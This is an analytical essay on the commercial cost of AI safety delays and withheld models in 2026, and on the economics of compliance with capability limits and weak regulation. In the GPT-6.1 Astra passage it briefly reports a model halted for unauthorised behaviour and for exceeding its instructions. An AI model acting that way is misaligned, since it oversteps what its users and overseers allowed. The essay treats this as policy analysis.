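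Neither sum is what Anthropic would have lost without those models. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on an old Claude model, then switches to a new one and spends $110. All $110 counts as revenue from a new model, but Anthropic has gained only $10, unless the customer would otherwise have left for a competitor, in which case it has gained the full $110. The 80% share shows how fast customers switch to new models, but not how many would have stayed with the old ones.

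Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak, the company also warned that its safeguards "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits.

That warning comes from the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what might hurt investors. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Companies have a legal reason to include every plausible danger, since investors who lose money may later claim they weren't warned. So the warning is evidence that Anthropic considers the cost possible, but not of how large it would be.

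In the same part of the filing, Anthropic also warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents and regulation that harm the business. It thus tells investors that it may lose sales whether or not it has adequate safeguards. thezvi thinks that, across the filing as a whole, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

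### What a six-week delay costs

A rough estimate of the revenue lost to a delay needs three numbers:

lost revenue = quarterly revenue × extra share from the new model × weeks of delay ÷ 13

If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's quarterly revenue, six weeks without it would cost the company about $0.8 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million (16,956 × 0.10 × 6/13). The $16.8 billion estimate that circulated before the amended filing gives the same rounded result. The 10% is an assumption, and the loss changes in proportion to it.

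| Extra revenue from the new model | Six weeks late | Thirteen weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.16 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 10% | $0.78 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 30% | $2.3 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | $8.5 billion |

Anthropic's recent growth gives some idea of which row is realistic. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If new models had produced all of that increase, six weeks without them would have cost about $2.5 billion, close to the 30% row. The true loss is probably lower, because some of the growth must have come from new customers and heavier use of models already on sale.

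The table assumes that the loss ends when the new model arrives. But a delay could set back the company's whole growth path by six weeks, for example if each model helps to build the next. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, a company six weeks behind schedule earns about 16% less at any given time than it would have, or about $2.75 billion less a quarter at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The gap closes only when growth slows or the company catches up.

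Other factors reduce the cost. If the developer can shorten the later stages, the release is delayed by less than the start of training. Staff and chips can also be used for other work in the meantime. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it says costs much more than computing booked years ahead. A company that short of capacity can use chips intended for training to serve customers. But if it can't find another use for them, it often has to pay for them anyway, because many of its contracts don't allow cancellation.

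Anthropic can also afford the loss. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so $0.8 billion would be about 0.6% of its reserves. The same proportional delay could put a developer with one product and a few months of cash out of business.

Suppose an incident would force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for a quarter, and that those models supply 80% of revenue. If half of that spending moved to its older models, the company would lose about $6.8 billion. A six-week delay costing $0.8 billion would then break even if it lowered the chance of such an incident by about 12 percentage points, which is a lot to achieve in six weeks. The required reduction would be much smaller if the incident also brought lawsuits, or if the delayed model would have added only 2% to revenue.

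### Four commercial cases

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back something they could have sold, though they differed in how much of the product they withheld.

| Case | What the developer gave up | What it still sold | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General sales of its strongest model for about two months | Restricted access for defenders, and weaker Claude models | The number of organisations with access |
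| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | Wider sales of the strongest cyber tools | The rest of the model | The rating of the cyber risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The planned release | Existing models | The finding that the model fell short |
| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November | At least six weeks of work on the next model | Every existing product | The original start date and the length of the delay |

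Mythos Preview is the first of these cases and the one with the most revenue data. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though its strongest model was off general sale for most of that time. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, unless Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve many more customers.

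*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. That figure comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the lost revenue those organisations replaced without knowing what they pay. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, a two-month restriction used up between a sixth and a third of its time with little competition.

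OpenAI withheld a narrower part of GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that the company would limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else could still buy a leading general model, and thezvi counts Astra's strength among the reasons Anthropic struggled that quarter. Security firms outside the group lost the most, and OpenAI lost whatever they would have paid for the stronger tools.

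GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI withheld the whole model. The company halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Some of the cost would have arisen even without a safety policy, because businesses have good reason not to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The loss may also be temporary, since by late October thezvi was looking ahead to a GPT-6.2 Astra.

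Anthropic's November delay didn't remove any existing product from the market, so all of its cost is still to come. The company is moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If the delay is extended, the $0.8 billion estimate is closer to a minimum, though it still depends on the assumed 10%.

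The delay was also somewhat surprising. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, though the same filing disclosed the company's earlier training delay. Analysts whom Wang and Soni cite had argued that no leading developer would slow down while rivals could gain from it. Anthropic's decision counts against the strongest version of that claim, but six weeks is short enough to be consistent with a weaker one.

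### The share price on the day of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on 30 November and closed at $106.45. If investors had thought only about lost sales, the price should have fallen slightly. Some may have decided that safer models would bring fewer lawsuits and withdrawals, or more customers. Others may have expected Amodei's call for regulation to lead to rules that slowed Anthropic's rivals too. Investors could also have concluded from the delay that the company was confident enough in its lead to give up some of it.

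The size of the rise is a reason to doubt that the delay explains all of it. If Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion beforehand, the value Yeni Şafak reported for the planned listing, the rise added about $160 billion, or roughly 200 times the revenue lost in the worked example. For the delay to explain all of that, investors would have had to value six weeks of safety work, or what it revealed about the company, at about $160 billion. The timing is also ambiguous, because the shares were up only 8% at $99 when the *Financial Times* reported on them earlier that day, and about half of the rise came later.

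Economists usually study such a reaction by subtracting the part of the rise that the whole market's movement explains, then comparing the remainder with the share's ordinary daily swings. That comparison requires a long price record, and Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November. If the whole rise was specific to Anthropic and daily changes followed a bell curve, a rise this large would occur by chance about once in five years with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of 5%, or about once a month with one of 10%. A few days of trading is too short a record to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

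The ordinary swings were probably large. In October, investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). AI shares were also falling around the world because investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. With swings of that size, a 16% rise in a day could have many causes.

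The rise does count against the prediction that investors would immediately punish any developer that slowed down. Stronger evidence would come from investors' reactions to several delays at different companies, adjusted for general market movements, and from whether Anthropic loses sales after the delayed model's planned release date.

### Restriction as marketing

A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also telling customers that the model is very capable. On this view, the warning about Mythos was an advertisement, and Project Glasswing was a way to sign up large organisations as customers before the general launch. eido-askayo suggests that such a company starts to look less like an ordinary vendor and more like "a manager of sensitive capability", a role that could help it win contracts with governments and utilities.

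Publicity around a restricted model could raise sales of the developer's other models, and this benefit belongs in T in the formula. If the publicity raised Anthropic's sales of its other models by 1%, it would bring in about $170 million a quarter, which would offset a good part of the loss from a narrow restriction.

But a restriction advertises a model only if buyers believe the claim behind it. A developer with a mediocre model would lose little by withholding it and calling it dangerous, so withholding alone doesn't show that a model is good. Restricted access is more convincing, because the vetted users can try the model and tell others whether it works. The marketing view also fits some cases poorly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of unauthorised behaviour, which is unlikely to attract buyers, and Anthropic's November delay concerned a model it had not yet trained.

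A commercial benefit doesn't show that the safety concern was insincere, since a company can have both motives. Sales records would help separate the two. If marketing was a large part of the benefit, organisations that joined Glasswing should have increased their spending on other Claude models faster than similar organisations that didn't join. Only Anthropic has the data to make that comparison.

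## Whether stricter limits weaken the incentive to comply

A developer that weighs the cost of meeting a limit against the penalty for breaking it has more reason to break a strict limit than a lenient one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stricter limit costs a developer more to meet.
2. The expected penalty (the probability of being caught and sanctioned, multiplied by the size of the sanction) stays the same when the limit tightens.
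3. Each developer compares the two and complies only if complying costs no more than the expected penalty.
4. So fewer developers comply with a stricter limit.

The conclusion is about how many developers comply, not how much danger they remove. If every developer meets a lenient limit and three-quarters would meet one that requires each to remove twice as much danger, the stricter limit removes 50% more danger in total.

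### The economics of breaking rules

The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker defined crime broadly enough to include tax evasion and other white-collar offences, so the theory extends easily to companies.

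Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on pollution control, gives the version that economists use for firms. A firm that cares only about profit, and doesn't mind risk, complies if and only if

c ≤ π × P

where c is the firm's cost of complying, π is the probability that someone detects a breach, and P is the penalty. For an AI developer, c is the net cost, after subtracting any extra business and avoided losses. Firms that can comply cheaply do so, and the rest take the risk.

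This inequality treats compliance as all or nothing, but offenders also choose how badly to break a rule. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. The punishment provides no marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from a heavier penalty for a worse offence. Similarly, if a developer faces the same fine for a small breach and a large one, then once it has decided to exceed the limit, it cannot reduce its fine by staying close to it.

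W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to the choice of standards in *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979). Assuming a lump-sum penalty, they concluded that an agency that can't afford to enforce full compliance should, in most circumstances, set a less strict standard than it would if everyone obeyed. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on the form of the penalty.

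### A flat penalty

Suppose a limit requires every developer to reduce a dangerous ability by s units. The reduction costs a developer θs² million dollars, where θ (theta) measures how hard the reduction is for that developer. Because s is squared, each further unit costs more than the last, as when a data filter has to remove more and more useful science. θ is near 0 for a developer that sells nothing related to the ability and near 1 for one whose main product depends on it, and developers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected penalty for any breach is $4 million, for example from a 10% chance of a $40 million fine.

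A developer complies if θs² ≤ 4, or equivalently if θ ≤ 4/s². At s = 2 every developer complies, since even the one with θ = 1 pays only $4 million. At s = 3 the cut-off is 4/9, so 44% comply. They each make a reduction of 3 and the others make none, so the average reduction is 1.33. At s = 4 only 25% comply and the average reduction is 1.

Above s = 2, the average reduction is 4/s, so doubling the strictness halves it. Developers that stop complying go from full compliance to none, rather than making a slightly smaller reduction. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, credits Viscusi and Zeckhauser with analysing this jump.

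The result also depends on how costs vary between developers. Suppose instead that 90% of them have θ = 0.25 and the other 10% have θ = 1. At s = 2 they all comply, and the average reduction is 2. At s = 4 the 10% with higher costs stop complying, but the average reduction rises to 3.6 because the rest still comply. So even with a flat penalty, a stricter limit can increase the average reduction when only a few developers find it hard to meet.

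Those few developers may matter most, though. A developer with a high θ may have the best flaw-finding model, because its model's coding ability and attacking ability are closely connected. An attacker who can use any model will also choose the one with the weakest safeguards, whatever the average. If we judge each limit by the least careful developer, the limit at s = 2 achieves a reduction of 2 and the limit at s = 4 achieves none.

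A study of used motor oil suggests that stricter rules can in practice weaken the incentive to comply. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen 1998) cites an estimate by Sigman that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring reuse or recycling would significantly increase illegal dumping, which was more hazardous than the legal disposal it would replace. The comparison with AI is loose because people can dump oil unseen, while a leading AI developer has few competitors and many observers.

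### A graduated penalty

Suppose the developer instead faces an expected charge of $2 million per unit of shortfall, rather than a flat penalty. If it reduces the ability by a units, it pays θa² for the reduction and 2(s − a) for the shortfall. Further reduction costs 2θa per unit and avoids a charge of 2 per unit, so the developer stops when 2θa = 2, at a = 1/θ, unless it reaches the limit first.

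A developer with θ = 0.5 therefore makes a reduction of 2. If the limit is s = 2, it complies exactly, at a cost of $2 million. If the limit rises to s = 4, it still makes a reduction of 2, because the next unit costs as much as before and the charge per unit hasn't changed. But it now also pays $4 million for its shortfall, bringing its total burden to $6 million. Heyes points out that a limit enforced this way gives firms the same incentives as a tax on each unit.

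Developers with lower costs do respond to the stricter limit. A developer with θ = 0.25 makes a reduction of 2 when the limit requires 2, and a reduction of 4 when it requires 4. The average reduction over all developers is 1 + ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it keeps rising as the limit tightens.

| Strictness | Flat penalty: share complying | Flat penalty: average reduction | Graduated penalty: share complying | Graduated penalty: average reduction |
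|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 50% | 1.69 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.33 | 33% | 2.10 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 25% | 2.39 |

At s = 4, the same quarter of developers comply fully under either penalty. The average reduction is more than twice as large under the graduated penalty, because developers that miss the limit still make some reduction. A regulator that counted only compliant developers would see no difference between the two schemes, and would wrongly conclude that tightening the limit had made the graduated scheme less effective.

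A developer can also spend money on reducing the penalty instead of the danger. In a 1989 model by Kambhu, which Heyes describes, a firm can hire lawyers to argue its fine down. Suppose that lawyers cost the developer with θ = 0.5 a fixed $1.5 million and halve its charge to $1 million per unit. At s = 2 they aren't worth hiring, because the developer can comply for $2 million. At s = 4, hiring them lowers its total cost from $6 million to $5 million, and it then makes a reduction of only 1. Doubling the strictness therefore halves the developer's reduction from 2 to 1, even though the penalty is graduated.

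Kambhu's model always gives this perverse result for firms that break the rule. Heyes attributes that to the model's assumptions, including a linear penalty, but thinks the basic insight is useful. For AI developers, the equivalent of hiring lawyers might be disputing how testers measured a capability.

### Leaving the market or the scheme

A developer may leave if its burden rises. Suppose that staying is worth $5 million to each developer. Under the graduated penalty, the burden on a developer that misses the limit is 2s − 1/θ. At s = 2 and s = 3, this burden never exceeds $5 million, so every developer stays. At s = 4, it exceeds $5 million for every developer with θ above one-third, so these developers, two-thirds of the total, leave.

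When developers leave, the effect on safety depends on whether they leave the market or only a voluntary scheme. If they withdraw their models from the market, nobody can misuse those models there, but legitimate customers lose them too. If they only leave a voluntary scheme, they can keep selling the models without any reduction. In that case, the average reduction at s = 4 falls to 1.29, which is less than at s = 2.

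No developer would leave under the flat penalty, because breaking the limit never costs more than $4 million. A stricter limit therefore mainly reduces effort under a flat penalty and participation under a graduated one. A government that can compel every developer to take part has less reason to worry about a graduated penalty than the organisers of an industry agreement, whose members can leave.

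Enforcement mistakes make leaving more attractive. If inspectors sometimes penalise compliant firms, some firms will do more than the rule requires, just to be safe, and others may avoid the business altogether. Heyes calls this "regulatory chill". A developer might react the same way if its model would pass a capability test on most runs but fail on a few.

### Whether a stricter limit always costs more

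At any one time, a stricter limit of the same kind costs at least as much to meet as a lenient one, because a developer that meets the stricter limit also meets the lenient one. But the extra cost may be tiny. In the filtering studies, models could lose detailed knowledge of virology with almost no effect on their other abilities. If θ were no higher than 0.25 for any developer, they would all comply with the flat-penalty limit up to s = 4. The argument that stricter limits weaken the incentive to comply is much stronger for cyber ability and AI research, where a further reduction soon affects skills that the developer sells.

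Costs also change over time. If a new method halved the cost of every reduction, the share of developers complying at s = 4 under the flat penalty would rise from a quarter to half, and the average reduction would double to 2. Anthropic's staged classifiers cut the computing needed for screening by far more than half, but they don't recover the sales lost to refusals, so the total cost of the limit falls by a smaller proportion.

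A strict limit may lead to cheaper ways to comply, because developers that don't yet meet it gain more by looking for them than developers that already do. A rule-maker could also announce a tighter limit in advance, to give developers time to find a cheaper way to comply before they have to choose whether to comply.

Progress in AI, by contrast, makes a capability limit harder to meet even when the rule stays the same. A limit usually permits a fixed level of capability, so the reduction it requires, s, is the difference between that level and what the model could otherwise do. If the last model exceeded the level by 2 units and a new one would exceed it by 4, s doubles. With a flat penalty and no improvement in methods, compliance would then fall from 100% to 25%. Safeguards therefore have to become cheaper to keep compliance where it was.

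### Whether the penalty can rise with the limit

The flat-penalty result also depends on the expected penalty staying at $4 million. If the rule-maker raised it in proportion to strictness, to $6 million at s = 3 and $8 million at s = 4, the share of developers complying would still fall, to 67% and then 50%, but the average reduction would stay at 2. To keep every developer in compliance, the penalty would have to rise as fast as the cost of complying, to $9 million and then $16 million.

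A penalty can also grow faster than the breach. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, assume that each additional unit of excess pollution adds more to the fine than the one before. Suppose the expected penalty, in millions of dollars, is half the square of the shortfall. A developer with θ = 0.5 then makes a reduction of s/2, which is 1 unit at s = 2 and 2 units at s = 4. A stricter limit now increases the developer's effort, because it starts with a larger shortfall and each unit adds more to the penalty. Its total burden also rises, from $1 million to $4 million, so the limit could still drive it away.

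Expected penalties often rise with the size of an offence even if the fine doesn't, because, as Stigler notes, the state pursues serious offenders more persistently. In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones reviewed the inspection and penalty policies of US regulators in the 1980s and found, besides flat fines, a range of schemes in which the expected penalty varied. Whether stricter limits reduce compliance therefore depends on the penalty scheme.

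But penalties can't be raised indefinitely. Many laws cap them, and a court may refuse to impose a very severe fine that it rarely uses. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a start-up with a powerful model and few assets may have little to fear from a large fine. Heyes reports evidence that some large US corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits how much they can lose.

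When the penalty is fixed, the rule-maker can still adjust the limit. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* argues this formally and finds that choosing the standard can effectively replace choosing the fine. An order to withdraw a product avoids part of the problem with a fixed penalty, because it costs the developer more when the product earns more. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had this property.

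### Why firms comply when fines are low

Firms in the United States seemed to comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though the expected fines were too low to justify the cost of compliance. Cohen reports an average compliance rate of 75% in the American pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985. Heyes cites Connecticut, where regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, which is less than $6 per violation when spread across all known violations.

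Official compliance figures may be too high, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. Cohen cites a 1979 government audit which found that only 200 of 921 pollution sources listed as compliant, or about 22%, actually were. Heyes gives a figure of 3% for what appears to be the same audit. Either figure would make it less puzzling that firms comply, but would not remove the puzzle, since fines this small would persuade hardly anyone.

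Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). If complying costs a developer $5 million a year and the largest possible penalty is $4 million, even certain punishment wouldn't make it comply. In the simplest version of Harrington's scheme, an inspector who finds a first breach imposes no penalty but moves the developer into a target group. A developer in that group is fined the full $4 million for a breach and leaves the group after a clean inspection.

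If inspections happen every year, a developer that always breaks the limit pays $4 million a year. One that complies only while it is in the target group spends $5 million every second year, an average of $2.5 million a year. The second strategy is cheaper, so the developer complies half the time. Because it never pays a fine, it would seem to an outsider to be obeying a rule that nobody enforces.

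Strictness still matters in this scheme. Once compliance costs more than $8 million a year, the developer does better to pay $4 million every year and never comply, though the threat of closer attention has doubled the compliance cost it will bear. The voluntary US scheme for testing models before release might have a similar effect, if refusing to take part brings closer scrutiny.

Later work makes Harrington's result less certain. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that it may not hold if firms differ and the agency doesn't know their costs, which is surely the situation with AI developers. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory, moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. The participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, and a simple model of imperfectly rational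 choice explained the difference.

Heyes and Rickman proposed another explanation in *Regulatory dealing*: an agency may tolerate breaches of some rules in return for compliance with others. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each of which costs 15 to meet and carries a maximum penalty of 10. The firm will break both, even if the agency punishes every breach. But if the agency ignores one breach on condition that the firm obeys the other rule, the firm pays 15 instead of 20 and accepts. The deal would backfire with a firm already willing to obey both. A government might similarly overlook an AI developer's missed reporting deadline to secure compliance with a strict limit on biological capabilities.

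Companies comply partly for reasons outside the enforcement scheme. Cohen suggests that managers may care about the company's image, believe that compliance is right, or fear a reaction from customers and investors. They may also overestimate how likely the government is to monitor them, as small producers of hazardous waste did in a survey.

These motives add a term to the right-hand side of the inequality:

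c ≤ π × P + m

where m is what compliance is worth to the developer for reasons of reputation and conviction, leaving out anything already subtracted from c. If m is $5 million in the flat-penalty example, developers compare their costs with $9 million instead of $4 million, and they all comply up to s = 3. At s = 4, 56% still comply and the average reduction is 2.25, compared with 25% and 1 without the extra motive. The decline starts later, but it still happens.

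That calculation assumes that m stays the same when the limit tightens. It might rise if customers give a developer more credit for meeting a demanding standard, or fall if staff who would willingly obey a reasonable limit think a very strict one is foolish. Heyes describes two findings from other researchers that could make a fall worse. Frey argued that people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them. Scholz argued that people comply more readily when those around them do, in which case the first few developers to abandon a strict limit would weaken the motive for the rest.

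### Evidence from AI developers

In 2026, Anthropic did more than the very strict June order required, and OpenAI accepted the milder request about GPT-5.6. Anthropic's compliance is evidence that developers don't always resist very costly limits. But the order had legal force and the request didn't, so comparing the two cases can't show how strictness alone affects compliance.

Company policies also give little evidence that developers avoid strict promises. In METR's comparison, almost as many policies included conditions for halting development as for halting release, although halting development is the more demanding commitment. But a condition requires nothing of a company until a model meets it, and each company chose its own conditions. Developers that set their own thresholds under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Code of Practice can likewise choose ones they expect to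 meet, so high compliance could mean that the limits are lenient.

Anthropic's proposals on delay fit the argument somewhat better. Amodei reportedly wanted Congress to impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, which is longer than the six-week minimum that Anthropic adopted alone. One would expect this difference if a company will voluntarily accept only a limited burden. But the two delays apply to different stages of work, and each day of delay hurts Anthropic less when its competitors are slowed too, so the difference may have nothing to do with strictness.

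None of this evidence isolates the effect of stringency. That would require a limit that became stricter while the penalty, the testing and the position of rivals stayed the same. A regulator could do this by lowering the permitted level of cyber ability for one group of models a year before another. Researchers would then have to measure how far each developer reduced the ability, as well as whether it passed, because the pass rate can fall under a graduated penalty even as safety improves. With so few leading developers, one company's decision to leave could determine the result.

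## Whether lenient limits can reduce safety

A lenient limit costs less to meet than a strict one, so more developers are likely to meet it. But it can still make a product less safe than having no limit at all. This can happen when two companies build the product one after the other and the limit applies only to the second. The first company can then do less to make the product safe, because it knows the second will have to make up for it.

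In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in a mathematical model that lenient limits can reduce safety. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds a clinical-notes application on another company's AI model. He explains that a rule for the application company alone could make it do more safety work while the AI developer does less, and the product might end up no safer.

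### The fine-tuning game

Many AI products are made in two stages. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) defines such a specialist as anyone who fine-tunes (trains further) or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats this arrangement as a game between the two companies. In that game, a specialist will either put effort into improving the model, sell it unimproved, or stay out of the market.

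The 2025 version adds safety and a regulator:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build into the model, or gives up.
4. The specialist sees the result and adds performance, safety or both, or gives up. It can't take any away.
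5. The finished product earns revenue, which the companies share as agreed.

Each company cares only about its own profit, and the developer can predict how the specialist will respond. A minimum safety level corresponds to a maximum level of a dangerous ability.

Laufer and colleagues say that a game exhibits backfiring if some floor above zero makes the finished product less safe than the same two companies would have made it with no regulation. A floor can therefore backfire even if both companies obey it.

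### A worked example

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies choose. The developer brings the model to safety level a, and the specialist raises it to b. Revenue equals b, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. If they share revenue equally:

developer's profit = 0.5b − a²

specialist's profit = 0.5b − (b − a)²

Without a floor, the specialist always adds 0.25, because any further safety would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

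Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, just below the product's existing safety of 0.5. The developer can now contribute nothing, leaving the specialist to supply all 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245 in revenue, so its profit is only 0.0049, but that is still better than quitting. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, compared with 0.1875 before, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

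Laufer and colleagues use the same floor in their proof but let the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises to 87.75%, and the developer contributes 0.245 and earns 0.8775 × 0.49 − 0.245² = 0.36995. The arithmetic is correct, but the split leaves the specialist with no profit, which a real specialist would be unlikely to accept. The result doesn't depend on that split, since the product also ends up at 0.49 when the companies share equally.

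A fall of 0.01 is small, but lower floors can reduce safety more. With an equal split of revenue, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to exactly the floor, a loss of up to a quarter. At 0.375 or below, the developer's half of the revenue from a barely compliant product is no more than the 0.1875 it already earns, so it has no reason to change. The range of floors that reduce safety depends on bargaining power. It runs from about 0.30 to 0.5 if the developer takes 80% of the revenue, and from 0.45 to 0.5 if it takes 20%.

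### The conditions for backfiring

The theorem for this version shows that whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both companies receive some of the revenue, some floor on the specialist makes the product less safe than it would be with no floor. Without a floor, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, so the product loses a unit of safety for every unit the developer cuts. If a floor is set just below the level the product would otherwise reach, the specialist has to replace most of what the developer cuts, so the developer saves money and loses little revenue.

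A floor at or above the level companies would choose without regulation, 0.5 in the example, cannot reduce safety, because enforcement is assumed to be perfect and no product below the floor can go on sale. A lenient floor is therefore one below that level, and a regulator needs to know current practice to identify one.

In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended the theorem to games with both safety and performance. Suppose a company's cost is c₁p² + 2kps + c₂s², where p and s are the performance and safety it adds, and customers pay r₁ for each unit of performance and r₂ for each unit of safety. Backfiring occurs at some floor if, for both companies, k is smaller than all three of these:

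- √(c₁c₂)
- c₁r₂/r₁
- c₂r₁/r₂

k measures how strongly safety and performance conflict. If all the other parameters are 1, k has to be below 1, which ensures that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The printed theorem places the floor just below the developer's own safety level. This seems to be a mistake, because the proof requires the floor to be just below the finished product's safety level.

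Adding a weak floor for the developer doesn't stop the specialist's floor from backfiring. If the specialist's floor is 0.49 and the developer's is 0.1, the developer contributes 0.1 and the product still ends up at 0.49. To prevent backfiring, the developer's floor has to be about 0.24, almost as much as the developer would have contributed voluntarily. Floors that apply only to the developer never backfire in the model.

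### Regulation as a commitment device

Well-chosen safety floors can leave both companies better off. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without regulation. The product is also twice as safe as it would be without regulation.

The companies couldn't achieve this with a promise. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. If the specialist did that, the developer would earn 0.125, less than before the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it contributes only 0.25 from the start. Regulation acts as a commitment device by holding each company to a promise it would otherwise have reason to break.

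Laufer and colleagues prove that slightly higher floors benefit both companies under any division of revenue that gives each of them something. The regulator raises the developer's floor above its unregulated level by e, and the product's floor by 2e. In the example, each company gains 0.5e − e². The gain is largest at e = 0.25, when the floors are 0.5 and 1, and disappears at e = 0.5, when they are 0.75 and 1.5. Above that, the companies would prefer no regulation, although they could still make the product at a profit until its floor reached 2.

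Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation. But a developer would prefer that the rule apply to someone else. If the floor of 1 applied only to the specialist, the product would be just as safe, but the developer would contribute only 0.29 and earn 0.41, while the specialist would earn nothing.

A better contract might have some of the same effect. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple revenue share isn't the best possible arrangement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models specialists who can pay the developer for extra safety training, which gives the developer a reason to do more than the law requires.

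### Applying the model to dangerous capabilities

A lenient limit can backfire only if the specialist can replace the safety that the developer leaves out. The specialist can often replace the developer's blocking by adding its own filters around the model. If the law required every application company to screen requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer might weaken its own filters.

A floor does not backfire if the law requires the ability to be absent from the model. Only the developer can filter the pretraining data, so a specialist that cannot remove the ability has to quit or find another supplier, and the developer has to do the work itself to keep its revenue. High costs for the specialist are not enough to prevent backfiring. If safety cost the specialist ten times as much in the example, the unregulated product would reach a safety level of 0.275, and floors from about 0.16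 up to that level would still backfire.

The specialist can also make a model more dangerous, a possibility the game leaves out. In their revision, Laufer and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for performance weakened a model's safety, especially when its weights were openly available. A limit on the developer alone might therefore fail to keep the finished product safe.

The model also measures only the finished product's safety. That makes sense for an error in a clinical note, but an attacker looking for software flaws can go to the developer's own model or to a different application. With a floor of 0.49, the product loses 2% of its safety, while the underlying model loses all of it. Even a floor of 0.6, which makes the product safer, cuts the developer's contribution from 0.25 to about 0.05. Any floor between 0.375 and about 0.93 that applies only to the specialist leaves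 the underlying model less safe than it would be without regulation. For dangerous capabilities, the range of harmful floors could therefore be much wider than the theorem implies.

A single number also doesn't show which dangers the safeguards cover. A developer could drop its biology safeguards while a specialist added cyber safeguards, and the total might stay the same.

But customers may pay very little for safeguards against biological weapons, because most of the victims would be other people. If safety brought in no revenue and didn't make performance cheaper, neither company in the model would invest in it, so a floor couldn't reduce their investment. Real developers do invest, partly because of their own policies and their fear of lawsuits. They would keep much of those motives if a law applied only to specialists, so they would probably cut back less than the developer in the example.

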